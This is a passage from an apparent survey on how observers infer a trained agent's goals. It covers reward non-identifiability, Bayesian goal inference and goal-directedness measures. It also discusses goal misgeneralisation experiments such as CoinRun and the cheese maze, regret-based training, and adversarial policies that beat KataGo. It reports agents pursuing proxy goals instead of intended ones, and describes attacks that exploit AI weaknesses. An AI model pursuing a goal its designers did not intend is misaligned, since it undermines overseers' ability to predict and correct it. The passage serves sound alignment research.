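| The opposite of the sensible reward | The sensible planner in reverse |

More data cannot help, since the argument already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy.

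Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy and takes only one more instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three pairs in the table are about as simple as a pair can be, because they consist of little more than the policy and a line or two of code. The fourth is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so it is at most slightly more complex than the sensible pair.

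They argue that the sensible pair is longer than the first three because it has to specify what the agent gets wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

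This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. Their result also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. The argument still holds without the conjecture, though. For an agent with no biases, the sensible pair may be as short as the others, in which case choosing the shortest program produces a tie.

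Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These cannot come from observation. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that inferring a reward requires a model of how behaviour depends on it, and that no simple model fully captures this for humans.

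How much the problem matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares the problem to physics, where two theories that will always make the same predictions are interchangeable. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict OpenAI Five's next move could use the account in which it is trying to lose, but an engineer who wants to correct its mistakes needs to know whether it is trying to win or lose, because that determines which moves are mistakes.

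Observers of a trained network also have evidence from outside its behaviour. In 2018, a hero controlled by OpenAI's network stood still behind a wall of rock. Its behaviour alone was consistent with wanting to stand there, but the reward function gave no reward for doing so, which made that goal implausible. Knowing how OpenAI trained the network served here as a normative assumption. That assumption can be wrong, because a network can learn to pursue something other than its reward.

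### Putting probabilities on goals

Instead of looking for the one right reward, an observer can ask how probable each candidate is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. This requires a model of mistakes, and a common choice is

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_g(s, b))

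Here Q_g(s, a) is the action value for an agent with goal *g*, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β measures the agent's reliability. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. In between, it makes mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

Under this model, an agent whose reward is zero everywhere would move at random, so purposeful play is evidence against that reward. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the standard example of a constant reward wrongly suggests that rewards can never be identified. They point out that the example fails in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where agents choose actions in this noisy way.

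Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each goal after each action:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(g) P(a | s, g)

Viewers often confused the Ms. Pacman agent whose goal was dots with the one whose goal was energy pills and ghosts. Suppose an observer considers these two goals equally likely and sets β to 1. At one junction, the left path has a long row of dots with a pill at the end. Using invented values, going left is worth 2 more than going right for the dots agent, and 1 more for the pills agent. By the formula, the dots agent goes left with probability 0.88 and the pills agent with probability 0.73.

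If the agent goes left, the probability that it wants dots rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.73), or 0.55. After five junctions like this and five left turns, it is

0.88⁵ / (0.88⁵ + 0.73⁵) ≈ 0.72

At a different junction, the dots are on the left and the pill is on the right. The agent that wants dots still goes left with probability 0.88, but the one that wants pills goes left with probability 0.12. One left turn raises the probability that the agent wants dots from 0.5 to 0.88. The observer would need eleven junctions of the other kind to become as confident. This is why researchers build situations that separate the candidate goals instead of waiting for such situations to come up.

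The accuracy of these figures depends on the observer's model of the agent and the list of candidate goals. If the observer halves β, treating the agent as less reliable, the single left turn raises the probability of dots to 0.73 instead of 0.88. If the observer instead adds a third goal that makes the left turn as likely as dots do, and starts all three goals at one third, the probability of dots after the turn is 0.47.

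The model also assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas a trained network may make the same mistake every time. Suppose the agent wants dots but a blind spot makes it turn right at every junction of the second kind. After five right turns, the observer would put the odds at about 20,000 to 1 that it wants pills. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that repeated errors distort an inference that assumes random ones.

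*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) deals with systematic errors by learning them from examples. In the paper's example, someone likes to walk to the grocery through a park to the north. A route that starts east is just as quick, so when this person sets off east, a method that assumes optimal behaviour can't tell whether they are going to the grocery or to work. An observer who knows the habit will guess that they are going to work.

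For each goal on a fixed list of candidates, GRAIL trains a network to imitate a set of demonstrations. Given part of a new journey, it measures how closely each network's actions match the observed ones and picks the goal whose network matches best. Unlike Bayesian inference, it does not use the formula above or assign a probability to each goal.

Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid with up to six goals and a simulated robot arm with up to four. They measured accuracy with the F₁-score, which runs from 0 to 1. GRAIL scored more than 0.5 higher than methods that train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent for each goal when the observed agent systematically preferred some routes over equally good ones. Its lead was about 0.1 to 0.3 when the observed agent behaved suboptimally, and the methods scored about the same when the agent behaved flawlessly.

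The demonstrations supply the link that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing between each goal and the behaviour it produces, including errors. But someone has to know which goal the demonstrator was pursuing. Researchers can easily arrange this for a person walking to a grocery, but OpenAI Five's goal is what the observer is trying to find out. Researchers could train other networks on different rewards and use their games as demonstrations, but they would have to assume that those networks pursue their rewards and share OpenAI Five's habits.

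### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The same formula underlies the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* for how well a goal predicts an agent's choices. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score is

max over β of the average of [log P_β(a | s, g) − log(1/n)]

The first term measures how well the goal predicts the action, and the second measures how well pure guessing predicts it. The observer does not need to know the agent's reliability, because the measure uses the β that fits best.

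In their example, a mouse can step left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes the model predict that it will do so with 80% probability. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

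A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, and note that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. An observer can therefore infer from a high score that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but still has to check whether the mouse runs towards it or away from it.

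Armstrong and Mindermann's other trick, a reward for whatever the agent does anyway, also applies here. If the choice of goals is wide enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about things other than the agent's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that this would not be enough.

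One of their experiments shows how a different goal can score higher than the agent's real one. An agent in a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes pushed it off course. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy each time. The more squares the goal included, the lower the policy scored on the reward it was optimal for, because reaching the goal by accident became easier. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved like an agent whose goal was only those squares.

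According to a theorem in the same paper, if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state of affairs, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. In the paper's example, an agent with a goal for next week must also look as if it has one for tomorrow. A Dota 2 hero's current actions can influence the result only through the state of the game a minute from now. We would therefore expect a hero that is playing to win to get a high goal-directedness score for some arrangement of the map in a minute's time, so such a score does not show that the hero looks no further ahead.

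Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MacDermott and colleagues' measure with the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No move is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They acknowledge that the measure gives this mouse a score of 0, but object that it gives every possible behaviour the same score, which makes all of them equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures the evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, and behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no such evidence.

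Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice raises a harder problem. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, and therefore on what the first mouse expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure treats everything outside the agent as an environment that doesn't respond to what it expects the agent to do, and that modelling the mutual guessing quickly becomes intractable. In Dota 2, where ten heroes react to each other, one can score a single hero by holding the other nine networks fixed and treating them as part of the environment. But the score then describes that hero's play with those nine networks, and might be different with others.

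Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits a system, though they accept that it can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues themselves concede much of this. The score depends on which variables the observer measures, so a low score may mean that the observer overlooked the right one. It also describes only the situations in which the observer collected the behaviour. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first steps lead them to spend their time in different places.

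### What behaviour can still rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can conclude about an agent in new situations under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect in its world, and that it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, a number from 0 to 1. The observer therefore knows the goal, and only the agent's beliefs are hidden.

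Then something changes, and the agent takes the change into account. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision whatever the agent's model is, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Suppose the change fixes some variable at the value *z*, and the agent has to decide in circumstances *c*. Write P_d for how often things happened in training when the agent took decision *d*, E_d for the corresponding average, and Y for the utility. The observer can rule out a decision *e* exactly when, for some other decision *d*,

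E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) − (E_e[Y | c, z] P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)) / (P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)) > 0

1 − P_d(z) is the share of training cases in which the variable had some other value. Nobody saw how those cases would have turned out with the value *z*. The first fraction uses the worst possible utility for them, 0, and the second uses the best, 1. The observer can rule out *e* if *d* at its worst is still better than *e* at its best.

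Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. The training data look like this:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Had that blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
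| Had that blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Had a different blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Possible rate of good outcomes with the second drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

In training, treatment 1 had good outcomes in 60% of all cases, against 40% for treatment 0. It also did better among the patients who already had the right blood pressure. An observer can't rule out either treatment, even though these results would naturally lead them to expect the AI to keep choosing treatment 1. Neither treatment at its worst beats the other at its best: treatment 1's worst minus treatment 0's best is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's worst minus treatment 1's best is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

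Bellot and colleagues show that this uncertainty is real by writing down two models of the disease that both reproduce the training data exactly. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients given the second drug, and treatment 0 works for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% of these patients and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI that had learned the second model would switch to treatment 0, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier behaviour.

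The data are still of some use, since both figures are above −1, the value for an observer who knows nothing. They would be more useful if the new circumstances had been more common in training. If the success rates among patients with the right blood pressure stayed the same, treatment 0 would be ruled out as the better treatment once those patients made up more than two thirds of the training cases. At 90%, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%. As the share falls towards zero, the range of possible success rates for each treatment widens to cover everything from 0 to 100%.

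Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges further. Whether the observer knows what has changed also matters. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, the observer can never rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges. If the agent's model is only approximately right about the training environment, the two figures in the example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has come to pursue its own idea of health instead of the measured outcome. If the AI counts as good at least 90% of the outcomes measured as good, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured outcome, both figures are −1 and the behaviour is no guide.

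These limits apply to an agent that reconsiders its decisions when it learns of a change. A trained network with fixed parameters may be easier to predict in one respect. If the change does not show up in its inputs, the network will respond to each input exactly as before, even if that no longer makes sense. An observer who knows that the agent works this way can predict some decisions that the theorem would leave open, but could not do so without that knowledge.

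Behaviour can also rule out goals, provided the observer can exclude lack of skill as the explanation. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure what an agent can do in controlled tests, work out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare that with what it does when left to itself. If a Ms. Pacman agent reliably reaches pills when the maze contains nothing else, lack of skill is a much less likely reason for it to turn away from them when dots are also available.

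## What changing the game reveals

When two candidate goals lead to the same moves in every ordinary game, researchers can build a game in which they lead to different moves. They look for a feature that always accompanied the intended goal in training, separate it from that goal, and watch which one the agent follows. The altered game is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations the agent met in training, so the agent's choice is evidence about intent in the predictive sense.

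### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

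Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

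In the original levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right would collect the same coins, cover the same ground and take the same time, so no statistic from those levels could have distinguished them. Neither an expert nor an algorithm for picking clips could have found a moment that showed which goal the agent had, because situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour never came up.

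The coin seems to have had some influence on the agent's route. Even a character that cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers worked out how often this would happen. Their agent ran into the coin more often than that.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also collected them everywhere else.

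Running to the end of the level still fits more than one goal. The agent might be trying to go right or to reach the wall that the coin used to be next to. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell these goals apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's value function gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view, and in the permeable-wall test the estimates peaked just before the wall. An observer who assumed the agent was heading for the place with the highest estimate would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

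But passing through the wall doesn't show that the network represents a destination. A network that simply pressed right when the path was clear and jumped when it was blocked would do the same.

### Cheese in the corner and keys without chests

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety in training helped less than it had in CoinRun. Agents trained with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

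In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained with the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top-right corner instead. They concluded that it pursues several goals, and then analysed its internals to find out how. An observer who had seen only one maze could have confidently named either the cheese or the corner as its goal, depending on the maze.

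An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which are displayed in a corner of the screen. The equivalent in Dota 2 would be a hero that kept collecting gold when there was nothing left to buy.

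### A preference for yellow

In these tests the researchers correctly guessed which features mattered, but such guesses can be wrong. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the red line didn't block the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The natural interpretation is that colour guided the agent more than shape did.

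Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So the agent may often have gone for the gem because it was the only object it could see.

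They built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and, here, its training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several, which navigated the maze just as well, had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem.

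If the agents were pursuing yellow, it should not have mattered whether the line was red or green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how the agents receive colour. A computer image has separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green one, so an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that uses the green channel will respond to a green line just as it does to a yellow one, while an agent that uses the red channel will not detect the green line.

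To check this, they compared each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between the gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. This supports their explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained, and they say that something else seems to be going on. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

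The original test compared two candidate goals, yellow things and lines, and most agents were apparently pursuing neither. Any test can show that one candidate predicts an agent's choices better than another, but nobody may have listed the best description, particularly when the agent receives the game in a different form from the people watching it.

Agents also reach objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80% of mazes may therefore not be pursuing the line at all.

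### The preferences of 108 maze agents

Most of these experiments test one pair of features at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) mapped agents' preferences over many objects and varied what the agents had previously learned to pursue.

Brown and Young trained agents to search small mazes for an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They first trained twelve agents on one object each, then made copies of each agent and trained every copy further on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue at this second stage because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel, so the results would have been symmetrical. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 including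 the original twelve.

For the test, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training forced the results to fit together. An agent could have chosen red rings over blue crosses, blue crosses over green circles, and green circles over red rings. Brown and Young checked for this with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. Each object *A* gets a single score V_A for a given agent, and the agent should choose it over *B* with probability

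P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. No set of scores can reproduce a circle of preferences like the one above. Brown and Young computed the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

That figure is an average over 298 agents, including another 190 whose training also featured objects that brought no reward. It excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. Even so, the result is striking because the agents had never faced these choices in training.

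A network that just moved towards whichever object it reacted to most strongly would also have consistent scores, so the scores predict an agent's choices without showing why it makes them.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much that feature matters to an agent. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result. The two studies used different networks, images and objects, so neither shows what reinforcement learning agents prefer in general. Even among Brown and Young's agents, one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

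Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. One agent learned to find blue diamonds in the first stage and red crosses in the second. At the end it valued crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. Much of its behaviour would have been hard to predict from its latest reward alone.

When the two goals shared a feature, learning the earlier one also interfered with learning the later one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained only on red crosses. This makes sense because an agent that already heads for red things will find the red cross without attending to its shape. For the same reason, some agents' rewards barely dipped when the goal changed.

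### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training, without looking at its behaviour. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the simplest version, the value *v* of an object is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. When an agent could reach object *a*, object *b* or neither, it reaches *a* with probability

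P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

Training on an object raises the numbers for its two features until its value reaches a fixed level, and leaves the others alone. Suppose that level is 1.4, all numbers start at zero and both features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross then gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to cross. An agent that has already trained on a red diamond starts the second stage with 0.7 for red, so the red cross is only 0.7 short of its target, and red and cross gain 0.35 each:

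| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

This small calculation reproduces the main patterns: the old shape keeps its value, the shared colour gains value, and the agent learns little about the new shape. It also predicts that if the second agent in the table meets a blue diamond and a blue cross, it should go for the diamond 45% of the time and the cross 32%, even though its most recent training was on crosses.

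The full method adds a table of numbers that lets some features learn faster than others, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers in all, which are the same for all 298 agents. They compared the result with versions that ignored the order of training or everything before the last stage. These are the shares of pairs, again without near-ties, for which each version picked the object that the agent reached more often:

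| Prediction based on | All mazes | Only mazes where the agent reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training history, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Whole history, ignoring order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Leaving out some mazes does not change which object the method favours, so the figures on the right are presumably lower because they include more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object. The right-hand column is the closer comparison for the 89.73% that Elo scores achieved. Knowing how an agent chose in other pairs is therefore more useful than knowing how it was trained, but training alone is still a good guide.

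The percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method. They also tested it on training histories left out of the fitting. The measured gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.153 for these histories, barely worse than the 0.151 for those used in the fitting, and much better than the 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also made fairly good predictions for agents with two stages.

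Order seems to matter less than the red diamond case suggests, since ignoring it made the method less than one percentage point worse. Brown and Young think their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that another seed can produce a different preference. Brown and Young reply that testing many combinations of objects serves a similar purpose to using more seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less so for single cases such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds. Their study also used only one kind of network and one kind of game. Nobody could yet use such a method to derive a list of OpenAI Five's preferences from its ten months of changing rewards.

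### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Ordinary variety in training may not correct an agent's goal, even though placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels largely can. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, an agent that always goes to the corner can still earn 99% of the possible reward. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so it may end with this one.

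They propose paying more attention to the levels where the agent does badly. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best achievable result and the policy's own:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected total reward. Minimax regret training aims for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. An adversary, in this case a program that selects training levels, looks for those with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing levels with the cheese somewhere else until going to the corner no longer pays.

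Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within a small margin of the minimax optimum is within the same margin of the best possible result on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as near-optimal if the levels where the two goals call for different behaviour are rarer than the margin.

The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels. The researchers tested real methods in three small games: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, where they could move the cheese and the dish separately, and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 1% in the dish game and about 10% in the other two, so the 2% that was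 enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so with even fewer.

They failed when the separating levels were very rare. The simpler adversary can only repeat levels that have already come up by chance, so it cannot use a kind of level that never appears. A more advanced adversary also edits levels, and it prevented misgeneralisation even when it started with no separating levels, as long as its edits could create them.

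Regret is also hard to measure, because it depends on the best possible result, which the program normally doesn't know. A practical substitute is the best result the agent has achieved in that level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered. The more advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave that adversary the true best result, it worked at every nonzero share they tested.

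This research aims to fix agents' goals, but it can also help observers find goals they hadn't thought to list. The adversary searches for levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could, so nobody has to guess beforehand that the agent might prefer corners. A person can then examine what the agent did instead in those levels. The search requires a reward that reliably measures the intended goal even in unusual levels, and it can't distinguish an agent pursuing a different goal from one that is bad at the game.

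### What strong play does not prove

Skilled agents can be bad at surprisingly basic things. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find the weaknesses of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well beyond human strength. It did so by steering KataGo into a kind of position that people handle easily but KataGo badly misjudged.

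For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the decisive loss. Looking further ahead made it less vulnerable, but it still lost 72% of 50 games even when it examined ten million positions for each move.

Players had used KataGo for years to practise and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. KataGo had not mastered the basic idea involved, but what it had learned gave the right answer in nearly every position that came up in normal play. Anyone watching would have assumed it had mastered the idea, because a human player that strong would have. The hide-and-seek agents that built forts but were no better than beginners at building a shelter are a milder example.

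Later attempts at defence suggest that the learned skill was narrow. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo trained on examples of the losing positions, a version trained for nine rounds against ever newer attackers, and a program with a different type of network. The extra training protected the programs against known opponents, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations that look much the same to a person. The researchers conclude that the programs still fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. They suspect that the cause is self-play, which OpenAI Five also used, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose its weaknesses.

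KataGo is still a strong player. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The failures show limits in KataGo's ability and give no reason to doubt that it is directed at winning. They matter for inferring intent because observers, like JerAx facing OpenAI Five, tend to assume that a strong player's odd moves have a hidden purpose. KataGo's 99% estimate would have seemed to confirm that assumption.

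### Unable, undecided or aiming elsewhere

An agent that behaves strangely in an altered game may likewise have lost its bearings instead of revealing a hidden aim. Langosco and colleagues suggest a way of telling these apart, which compares two kinds of explanation for a path τ through a game. One treats the path as the work of an agent with some goal *R*, and the other as the work of a device *d*, which has fixed responses and no goal:

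p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

The method counts behaviour as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but is more likely than not to have come from an agent. In a test on hand-made paths in a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the goal's former location. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route.

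This method works when there are only a few hundred squares that could be the goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it soon becomes impossible to compute in larger games, and that choosing sensible probabilities for the goals is hard. The answer also depends on what the devices can do. In the grid, a device could sense only what was directly in front of it, and one with a wider view could imitate more purposeful paths.

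An agent may also have had no settled preference for the test to reveal. A trained network will produce some action for any image, including images unlike anything in its training. But if training never rewarded one choice over the other, the agent's choice may depend on accidents such as the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents in the same way to reach a white line, and only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. That agent chooses gems, but this doesn't show that it had wanted gems all along and had followed lines only because there were no gems.

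A control helps with some of these difficulties. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether OpenAI Five was pursuing a win or its shaped reward. They could start games with the enemy's ancient unguarded and almost destroyed, and a barracks nearby. The barracks is worth up to 6 and winning is worth 5, so an agent that pursues the shaped reward has a reason to destroy the barracks first. If the heroes went for the barracks, the researchers could run the same games without it. If the heroes then destroyed the ancient at once, they could evidently win from that position, so they must have gone for the barracks for some reason other than being unable to win. That reason might still not be the reward, because destroying a barracks also strengthens a team's own creeps, which makes winning safer. To rule that out, the researchers would have to start the games with the ancient a single hit from falling.

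## What the network's internal state adds

Altered games can show which goal an agent follows, but not what inside the network makes it do so. Researchers can investigate this because they can record every number in a trained network while it plays. If a hero attacks a tower as part of a plan, the network should contain some sign of the tower's fall well before it happens.

### Decoding OpenAI Five's hidden state

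Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for signs of long-term plans in the hidden state, since little else in the network could keep a hero on the same course for long. They trained decoders, which were small multilayer networks, to predict future events from a hero's hidden state. Some predicted whether the hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building or reach a particular part of the map. Others predicted the loss of the team's own buildings, the gold the hero would gain, and whether it would soon kill or die.

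According to Berner and colleagues, the training signal from most of these decoders stopped before it reached the rest of the network, so whatever those decoders found was already in the network. The exception was an output for the probability of winning, which had a very small influence on the network.

To train a decoder, researchers need a correct answer, or label, for each moment. For an event such as a tower's fall, the label at step *t* was

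yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step further back, so it is γᵀ when the event is *T* steps away. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900, and OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second:

| Time until the tower falls | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
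| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |

The output therefore mixes how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. An output of 0.47 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 90 seconds, or that it has a 60% chance of falling in 30 seconds and will otherwise stand. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as probabilities.

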